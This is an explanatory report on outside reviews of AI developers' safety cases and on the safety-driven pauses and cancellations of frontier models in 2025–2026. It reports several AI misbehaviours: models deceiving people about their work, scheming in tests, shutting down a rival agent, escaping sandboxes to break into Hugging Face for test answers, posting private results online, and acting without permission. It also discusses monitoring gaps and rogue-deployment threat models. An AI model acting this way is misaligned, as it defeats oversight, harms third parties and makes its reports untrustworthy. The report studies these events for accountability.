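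They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a powerful system made a change that required no skill at deception, and the normal controls failed to catch it.

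DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, while its argument is about a model that intends harm. That reply is weak, because a saboteur who can make a disaster look like an honest mistake does not need much stealth either, at least the first time. A stronger reply is that the incidents were too small to count as severe harm. The safety case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's losses meet that definition, though Knight Capital's do not. But elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and a computer outage may not qualify, even an expensive one. The counter-examples undermine the premise as DeepMind wrote it, but they do not show whether a catastrophe of the kind DeepMind had in mind could happen as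 easily.

If the premise fails, the model's poor stealth is no longer enough to make it safe, and the case rests only on the model's lack of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found the evidence for this thin too. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably show the specific behaviours DeepMind measured, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in real use. They also noted a problem with any argument that a model is safe because it lacks a useful ability. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind's engineers are trying to build it. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer holds.

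The reviewers found important gaps in DeepMind's safety case when they judged it by the standard of a high-stakes deployment decision. It is unclear whether that was the right standard. The reviewers read DeepMind's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as exploratory research. If it was research, the criticism did not apply to DeepMind's actual reasons for deploying the model.

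Barrett and colleagues report no change to DeepMind's safety case, safeguards or deployment from their work. They write that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material before spending more time on it. They also worry that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases. They considered DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weak points. That explicitness is much of the reason outsiders could criticise it in such detail, and a developer that publishes a vaguer case, or none, avoids this kind of review.

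### A veto that Anthropic did not use

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models assessed included Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, published by the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia, attributed the higher rating to the models' behaviour in controlled tests. For example, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent when several agents shared a workspace.

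The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, and most include a separate judgement of likelihood or severity. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. In 2025 the company relied more on its models being too weak to do much damage.

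Some of this looks like a response to METR. The 2025 reviewers asked Anthropic to make clear which parts of its evidence mattered most, and METR objected twice to how the company handled evaluation awareness. Anthropic now says one limitation of its argument is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Others also worried about this, though, and without dated drafts the connection to METR is a guess.

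Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had much less information than the 2025 team, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any of the text. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process, although they made minor changes to wording, clarity and method after hearing from Anthropic.

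In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi writes that METR questions the risk report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. That would fit the earlier reviews, though a heading is too little evidence to say more. The review cannot explain the higher rating, because Anthropic had chosen that rating two months before the review came out.

A developer's power to block publication gives reviewers a reason to soften their wording from the start, even if the developer never uses it. Jurkovic and colleagues can vouch for their own text, but they cannot rule out that a developer has blocked some other review. Anthropic also checked the 2025 review before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the company was checking for leaks of confidential information, not approving conclusions about risk.

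### Reviews that follow the decision

| Argument reviewed | Review published | The models by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR, October 2025 | In public use |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | METR, March 2026 | In public use for weeks |
| Scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Ten months past the model card of June 2025 |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | METR, May 2026 | In public use for about three months |
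| Misalignment in Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Mythos 5 in public use; Model 2 in internal use |

A review this late may not help even with the next model, because that model may already exist. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and held back general access until June. METR's opinion in May covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic had by then had a stronger class of model for about three months.

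Faster reviews would help, but it is unclear how much faster they can get. Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months on a single round of criticism, with no reply from the developer and no second look. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research took until 5 November. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

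### Assessing companies instead of documents

One way to avoid the timing problem is to stop tying reviews to particular models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR plans to repeat such assessments periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing. This suits internal deployment, which can begin long before the public hears of a model.

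Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared a wide range of non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR then built its own case about the risk, whereas in the earlier reviews it had criticised a case written by the developer. It asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

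None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval, but it says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report therefore leaves out some interesting details that supported its main claims, without noting that they were removed.

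A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information, so outsiders cannot infer anything from a company's absence. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left, or whether all four would have stayed if METR's private reports to them had been worse.

METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. This led it to offer the silent exit and affected smaller judgements. The assessors set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases they left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader can't tell which omissions were ordinary editing and which were meant to preserve good relations. METR stands by its conclusions. It tentatively plans a similar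 exercise for late 2026, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

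## The November 2026 disagreement over Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic's RSP sets out extra precautions for when AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and in August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold. In November, after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, METR reported that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it by mid-July. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. By the end of the month it had also delayed a training run and restricted how it uses new models in its own research. METR's work may have contributed to these decisions, but Anthropic had come close to making the declaration before METR published.

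### Two years of progress in one

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode for the organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. If the time between models keeps shrinking, people have less time to check each one before it helps build the next.

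*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the exact definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". People could disagree about how to measure progress and which years count as "pre-AI-assisted". A forecast can also meet the threshold. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the policy calls for further measures when Anthropic's specialists observe or anticipate such an acceleration.

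Anthropic revised the threshold between its February and August risk reports and lists the update among the policy changes in the August report. The August report also covered speed-ups short of full automation, which METR (2026) had criticised the February report for leaving out. METR's criticism may have contributed to this addition, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to look at partial automation, since its staff by then relied heavily on AI that assisted them without replacing them.

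According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers by the time it crosses the threshold, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Playtech similarly lists more monitoring of what the models do, stronger infrastructure and more testing for weaknesses. The security makes sense because anyone who stole a model that speeds up AI research would get the speed-up too. Neither account includes a duty to stop training or withdraw a model, so Anthropic could honour the whole commitment without changing any release. Anthropic's own executives judge whether it has crossed the threshold, so an outside finding that it has can at most make it harder for them to deny it.

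### The claim in August

In the August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its products and systems. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Its confidence fell partly because its best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. The LessWrong post adds that the report's data showed capabilities growing faster than linearly.

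Everyone agreed that research had accelerated, and the open question was by how much. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had tried to estimate this from Anthropic's code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if a line of code was worth as much as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presented this as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed.

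Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic could have been too. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which a coding agent does not supply, so a company could double what each researcher produces and still get much less than double the improvement in its models.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, says the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, records of how much code people merged, and internal documents about research AI had done on its own. It also held about 15 interviews, according to the list quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

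METR had far more access than for its earlier reviews, but there were still limits. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR also depended on two Anthropic researchers who met its team often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR considers them the company's best-informed people on the subject, which made them the most able to correct its mistakes, but they also shaped the evidence it saw.

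The main public measurement uses a capability index, which combines scores from many tests into one number so that people can compare models from different years. The research organisation Epoch AI created the original index, and Anthropic has its own version that includes internal models. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

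Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Three unreleased models contributed to the gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says they finished training between July and October.

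Other analyses of the same kind of data give quite different estimates. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the acceleration would end once it drew level.

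The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than the models before it, and a larger run usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Ord thinks that, after allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year and then rises 19. The pace may have almost doubled, or one unusually large model may have added 9 points that will not come again. The year's total is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires results from later models. If the index keeps rising at the new rate, a one-time jump cannot be the whole explanation. thezvi argues that one could defend a single step at Mythos from the public models alone, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik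 Tadepalli also tried to undermine METR's result using public data and ended up convinced.

Ord's point still matters, because three unreleased models over a few months are a short record for inferring a lasting change in slope. METR's overall estimate is more uncertain than the index. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real improvement because the tasks covered are all well specified and easy to grade, though it also thinks that automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

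### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, a figure it reached partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in the company's training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted.

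The timing also seems to fit, since progress sped up in about October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, we can infer little from the initial timing about what has driven the acceleration since, and the case that AI is responsible depends mostly on later evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from staff, who told METR that AI mostly assisted their research and had not yet taken it over. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Mythos 5 was about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. The gap between 12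 and 2 supports METR's caution, because it means that either the staff greatly overestimated the benefit or something other than their own work was holding back progress.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could also depend on whether the policy counts the whole acceleration or just the part due to AI. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. AI would cause a full doubling only if the overall pace reached 2.25 times the old one, which is well within METR's range but above its central estimate.

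The baseline causes a similar problem. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had made them 10% faster, progress at 1.9 times the baseline would be 2.09 times the rate without AI, and so past the threshold. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the comparison would overstate the speedup. Rodriguez says that METR's analysis of Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97. That is technically "less than a factor of 2", the phrase in Anthropic's August report, but none of these methods is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

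### Low risk, but a threshold plausibly crossed

METR published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the pace of research in the autumn. The other reviews what Anthropic had written about its models as of 15 July. In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

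METR accepted Anthropic's view of the danger but doubted its judgment about the early-warning threshold. These positions are compatible because such a threshold is supposed to come before serious danger, so that a company has time to prepare. METR did not say that Anthropic had definitely crossed the threshold. The October estimate cannot show that Anthropic had crossed it by July, because two of the three unreleased models finished training after that.

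A strict burden of proof would require the safeguards once it was plausible that the threshold had been crossed, while a lenient one would let Anthropic wait for firmer evidence. METR had previously criticised how Anthropic supported its conclusions about automated research. This time it also doubted a conclusion that determined which safeguards the policy called for.

Some individuals went further than METR did as an organisation. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that from her reading of METR's report and the RSP, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year and said he had been seriously wrong. His change of mind shows that the report persuaded a well-informed reader, but it does not add a second measurement, since he was relying on METR's.

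### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, Anthropic had redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues two weeks earlier, which relied on far less confidential information.

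Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. This is a serious reason, because a public explanation of exactly how AI speeds up research could worsen the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, and a reader cannot tell how much each consideration influenced a given redaction.

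Ord's objection is about the index, which critics can examine because METR could publish it. But Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, points out that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says that evidence it cannot show critics made it take the doubling more seriously. The threshold depends on whether Anthropic's models improved twice as fast, which outsiders can partly check, and on whether AI was the cause, which they can barely check.

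Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the disagreement either. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. METR found no significant limit on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding. It wrote that readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports this. A subpoena would at least let someone outside the two organisations read the full report.

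### From "may" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its position on the threshold appeared in a prospectus filed with the US securities regulator. In the 2 November version, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not think any existing model had crossed it and was considering a change to the RSP to keep humans in control of developing frontier models. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously failed to notice large increases in its research speed in time, and might do so again. This is a serious weakness in a policy that relies on the company to recognise when it has crossed the threshold.

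When METR published three days later, Anthropic did not dispute the findings. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to the RSP, along with new safety and security measures.

The company changed its position within the week. On 10 November it filed another version of the prospectus, saying that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company reached this view from its overall pace of progress and its forecasts for coming models, not from the performance of existing ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress.

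METR's influence on the declaration is hard to separate from what Anthropic already knew. The change from "may imminently meet" to "met" came five days after METR published, and no other public event explains it as well. A company selling shares also has good reason to avoid a prospectus that looks out of date beside a prominent outside report. But Anthropic had the same internal data as METR, two of its researchers had helped to analyse it, and it had probably learned METR's conclusions before the filing of 2 November. METR and Anthropic may have changed their minds together as the results for new models came in. The most likely effect of METR's report is that Anthropic declared the crossing sooner than it otherwise would have.

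Anthropic's motives in the prospectus were also mixed. IT之家 mentions the sceptical view that a company might claim to be near self-improving AI to attract investors. Such claims do not seem to have deterred investors. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that they had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer by the fourth day of meetings with the company.

Anthropic's declaration that it has crossed the threshold may not trigger the full outside review that the RSP requires for heavily redacted reports on models past that threshold. Anthropic based the declaration on expected models, so it could say that no model in its next report has crossed the threshold, even though the company has.

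### A delayed training run and a two-week wait

At first Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of having crossed the threshold. Then, on 30 November, Dario Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is hostile to his proposals but reprints his announcement of the delay.

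Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. This directly addresses the danger behind the threshold, because it gives people time to study a model before Anthropic uses it to build a successor. But two weeks is short compared with the eleven weeks METR needed to assess the company's pace of research, or the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require.

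These two measures fit the commitment fairly well, since stronger security is part of what Anthropic planned to have in place at this point. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. In September, while METR was still at work, he had called for the industry to slow down, so he may well have favoured a delay whatever METR found. Freedom Bunker's account does not connect either measure to METR's report.

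Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This change hurts customers most and is probably the least related to METR's finding, which was about the speed of research, not what customers might do with a model. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November.

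## What stopped, delayed or narrowed AI model releases in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, AI developers are publicly known to have changed their plans for frontier models for safety reasons at least twelve times. Each time, they retrained a model, repaired a safeguard, limited who could use a model, paused training or cancelled a release. Outside testers prompted two of these changes and the US government apparently prompted two more. The other eight came from the developers' own tests and judgement, or from incidents in which a model had already done something it should not have. No public evidence links any of the twelve to an outside review of a written safety case.

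| Date | Model | Trigger | Change | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, early version | Outside test by Apollo Research, and Anthropic's own tests | More training before release | Fair |
| Summer 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and Claude models | Tests by US and UK government institutes | Security flaws fixed, filters redesigned | Good |
| February to June 2026 | Claude Mythos | Anthropic's concern about its hacking ability | Preview for a limited group, general release delayed | Fair |
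| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | US government | Public access suspended | Good on who acted, poor on why |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | US government request, apparently | Access limited to a few US companies | Poor |
| July 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Incidents during internal use | Pulled back from internal use | Good |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI's latest models | Hugging Face break-in, and tests of Astra | Two-week training pause, largest run put on hold | Good |
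| August 2026 | Astra | Internal test of hacking ability | Internal work paused until better secured | Good |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Internal test of hacking ability | Released with its strongest cyber features restricted | Fair |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's most capable models | Escape during training | Training and evaluation halted for 11 days | Good |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of honesty and obedience | Release cancelled | Good |
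| October to November 2026 | Anthropic's next models | Anthropic's decision to raise its standards | Training delayed by at least six weeks, some general releases paused | Fair |

The ratings in the last column reflect how specific the stated reason was and whether the dates fit. Most of the reasons come from the companies, which would rather describe a delay as prudence than as a failure.

### Faults that outside testers found

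Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined an early version of the model, saved during training. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates when doing so helped it reach a goal, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, the report on a model's tests that developers release at launch.

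Anthropic then released a different version of Opus 4 from the one Apollo had tested. The tested snapshot was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, which Anthropic had also found in its own testing. Apollo's tests often include instructions to pursue a goal at all costs, so an overly obedient model will do badly on them. Anthropic trained the model to resist harmful instructions and said it was confident this had largely dealt with Apollo's concerns as well. It also thought many of the snapshot's schemes would have failed in reality.

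That confidence depended on the inference that excessive obedience had caused the scheming, so fixing the obedience should also fix the scheming. This is plausible, but the only direct way to check it is to run Apollo's tests again on the final model. Apollo's advice applied to a version that no customer ever used, so Anthropic did not exactly reject it by releasing Opus 4. Apollo also can't take full credit for the extra training, since Anthropic had found the same fault and would probably have fixed it anyway.

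Anthropic later somewhat tightened the link between versions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings in autumn 2025. It says the company tried to reproduce those findings and compared them with its own results on both the snapshots and the final model. This makes a fault less likely to go unnoticed from one version to the next, although the developer still does the checking.

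Government testers have had clearer effects. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models with the developers' consent. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker could combine the flaws to take control of the agent's session, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute attacked the filters that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and its reports also led to fixes. Anthropic said government testers found a way around its filters that was so general that the company redesigned them instead of fixing that one weakness.

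A working attack is hard to dispute because engineers can run it, repair the flaw and run it again to check the repair. The repairs also required little from either company, and neither had to give up a launch to make them. An objection to a premise in a safety case, such as the one Barrett and colleagues raised to DeepMind's claim about stealth, comes with no such demonstration. The developer can dispute the objection for months, and accepting it may mean giving up the conclusion that the model is safe.

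### Mythos, Fable and the US government

Anthropic was worried about Mythos's hacking abilities, so for the four months before general release it offered a preview only to a limited group. Amodei later wrote that the wait had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches. If he is right, few voluntary restrictions on record have set a developer back as much. The only known cause of the restriction is the company's own judgement.

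Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepted that many people saw Anthropic's decision to wait as responsible, but took it as a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. Outsiders may have had some influence on the decision, since METR gets access to Anthropic's models before release and CAISI had a testing agreement with the company. But neither organization could have required Anthropic to wait.

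The government had more power over releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest frontier model, because of security fears, according to *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Hyperdimensional by a former White House staff member. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be available to only a small set of US companies, at the government's request. Earlier that month the president had signed an executive order establishing a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. *What Should Be Done* argues that the programme had become a compulsory licence in practice, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get one. The essay also says that its views are not OpenAI's, which suggests that its author has a connection to a company that such restrictions would hurt.

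It is unclear what evidence the administration relied on. CAISI would be the natural source, but the same essay says its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not communicate with other agencies. The government may therefore have suspended Fable with little help from its own specialists. In May, when officials were still discussing whether to vet models before release, Hatheway objected that a review without consequences would not be real oversight. Fable's suspension was a severe consequence, but the government published no finding that Anthropic or anyone else could check.

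This uncertainty was expensive for developers because they earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and even a delay of weeks shortens that period. Hyperdimensional also argues that Anthropic needed large-scale use to improve Fable's safeguards, which had been very restrictive at launch. METR had relied on similar evidence when it accepted Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.6. Restricting a model limits the harm it can do, but it also means people learn about the model more slowly.

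The restriction did not end the product line. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that safety concerns had led it to pull back an unreleased model its staff had been using. The model had been told to keep its test results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

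A day later OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, and found answers to the test there. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and the other was a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI's response affected training more than sales. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training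 rewards its successes.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

Besides the break-in, OpenAI was responding to its conclusion on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards for a model at this level during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI therefore paused its internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

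A rule of this kind commits the company to acting on a test result. Once OpenAI's specialists thought Astra might have crossed the threshold, managers could have continued as before only by breaking or reinterpreting their own policy. An outsider who finds a safety case unconvincing usually has no such rule to invoke.

An audit might have prevented part of the problem. Before the break-in, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every training run or evaluation in which a model used tools. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing a list of those runs and evaluations with a list of what the company monitored. OpenAI closed the gap only after its models had attacked another company. It now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, which may help explain why coverage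 had been incomplete.

The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's setup of DNS, the internet's address system, and got limited internet access, which it used to query a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a "control room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

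OpenAI acted faster after these incidents than it is known to have done after any published review. It had direct proof that its containment had failed, and in July the failure had harmed another company. This fits the decision theory well, because a break-in raises the estimated probability that the next training run is unsafe far more than a reviewer's doubts do. It also makes the developer bear more of the loss, through lawsuits and public anger. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards that third parties approved. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents.

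### One Astra restricted, another cancelled

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). This is a restricted release like the one in the worked example. OpenAI's internal tests are the most likely cause, because the restriction covered the same ability that had triggered the August pause. But outsiders had also tested the model, and the public record does not distinguish their influence from that of OpenAI's staff.

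OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done for users. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reprints her account.

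OpenAI's cancellation is the clearest case in the record of a developer abandoning a public release over safety findings, and the findings came from inside the company. The decision was comparatively easy because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a risky one. Sam Altman treated the cancellation as a normal business decision because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later releases. The case therefore does not show what OpenAI would do if its safety staff distrusted a model that customers loved.

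### Anthropic's delay came before METR's report

More than a month before Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic had decided to postpone training its next frontier model. Tech Trenches found the delay in a version of the company's share prospectus filed on 26 October, where Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay training a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

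METR did not publish its findings until 5 November, so publication cannot have caused the delay. METR's private work might have, since its team was three days from finishing when Anthropic filed the prospectus. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei attributes the delay only to the company's wish to meet a higher standard.

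Outsiders cannot confirm how long the delay was, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see when training starts. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and this seems right. The filing is better evidence than the essay that a delay took place, but it is little better as evidence of whether anyone outside the company influenced the delay.

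### Outside findings that changed nothing visible

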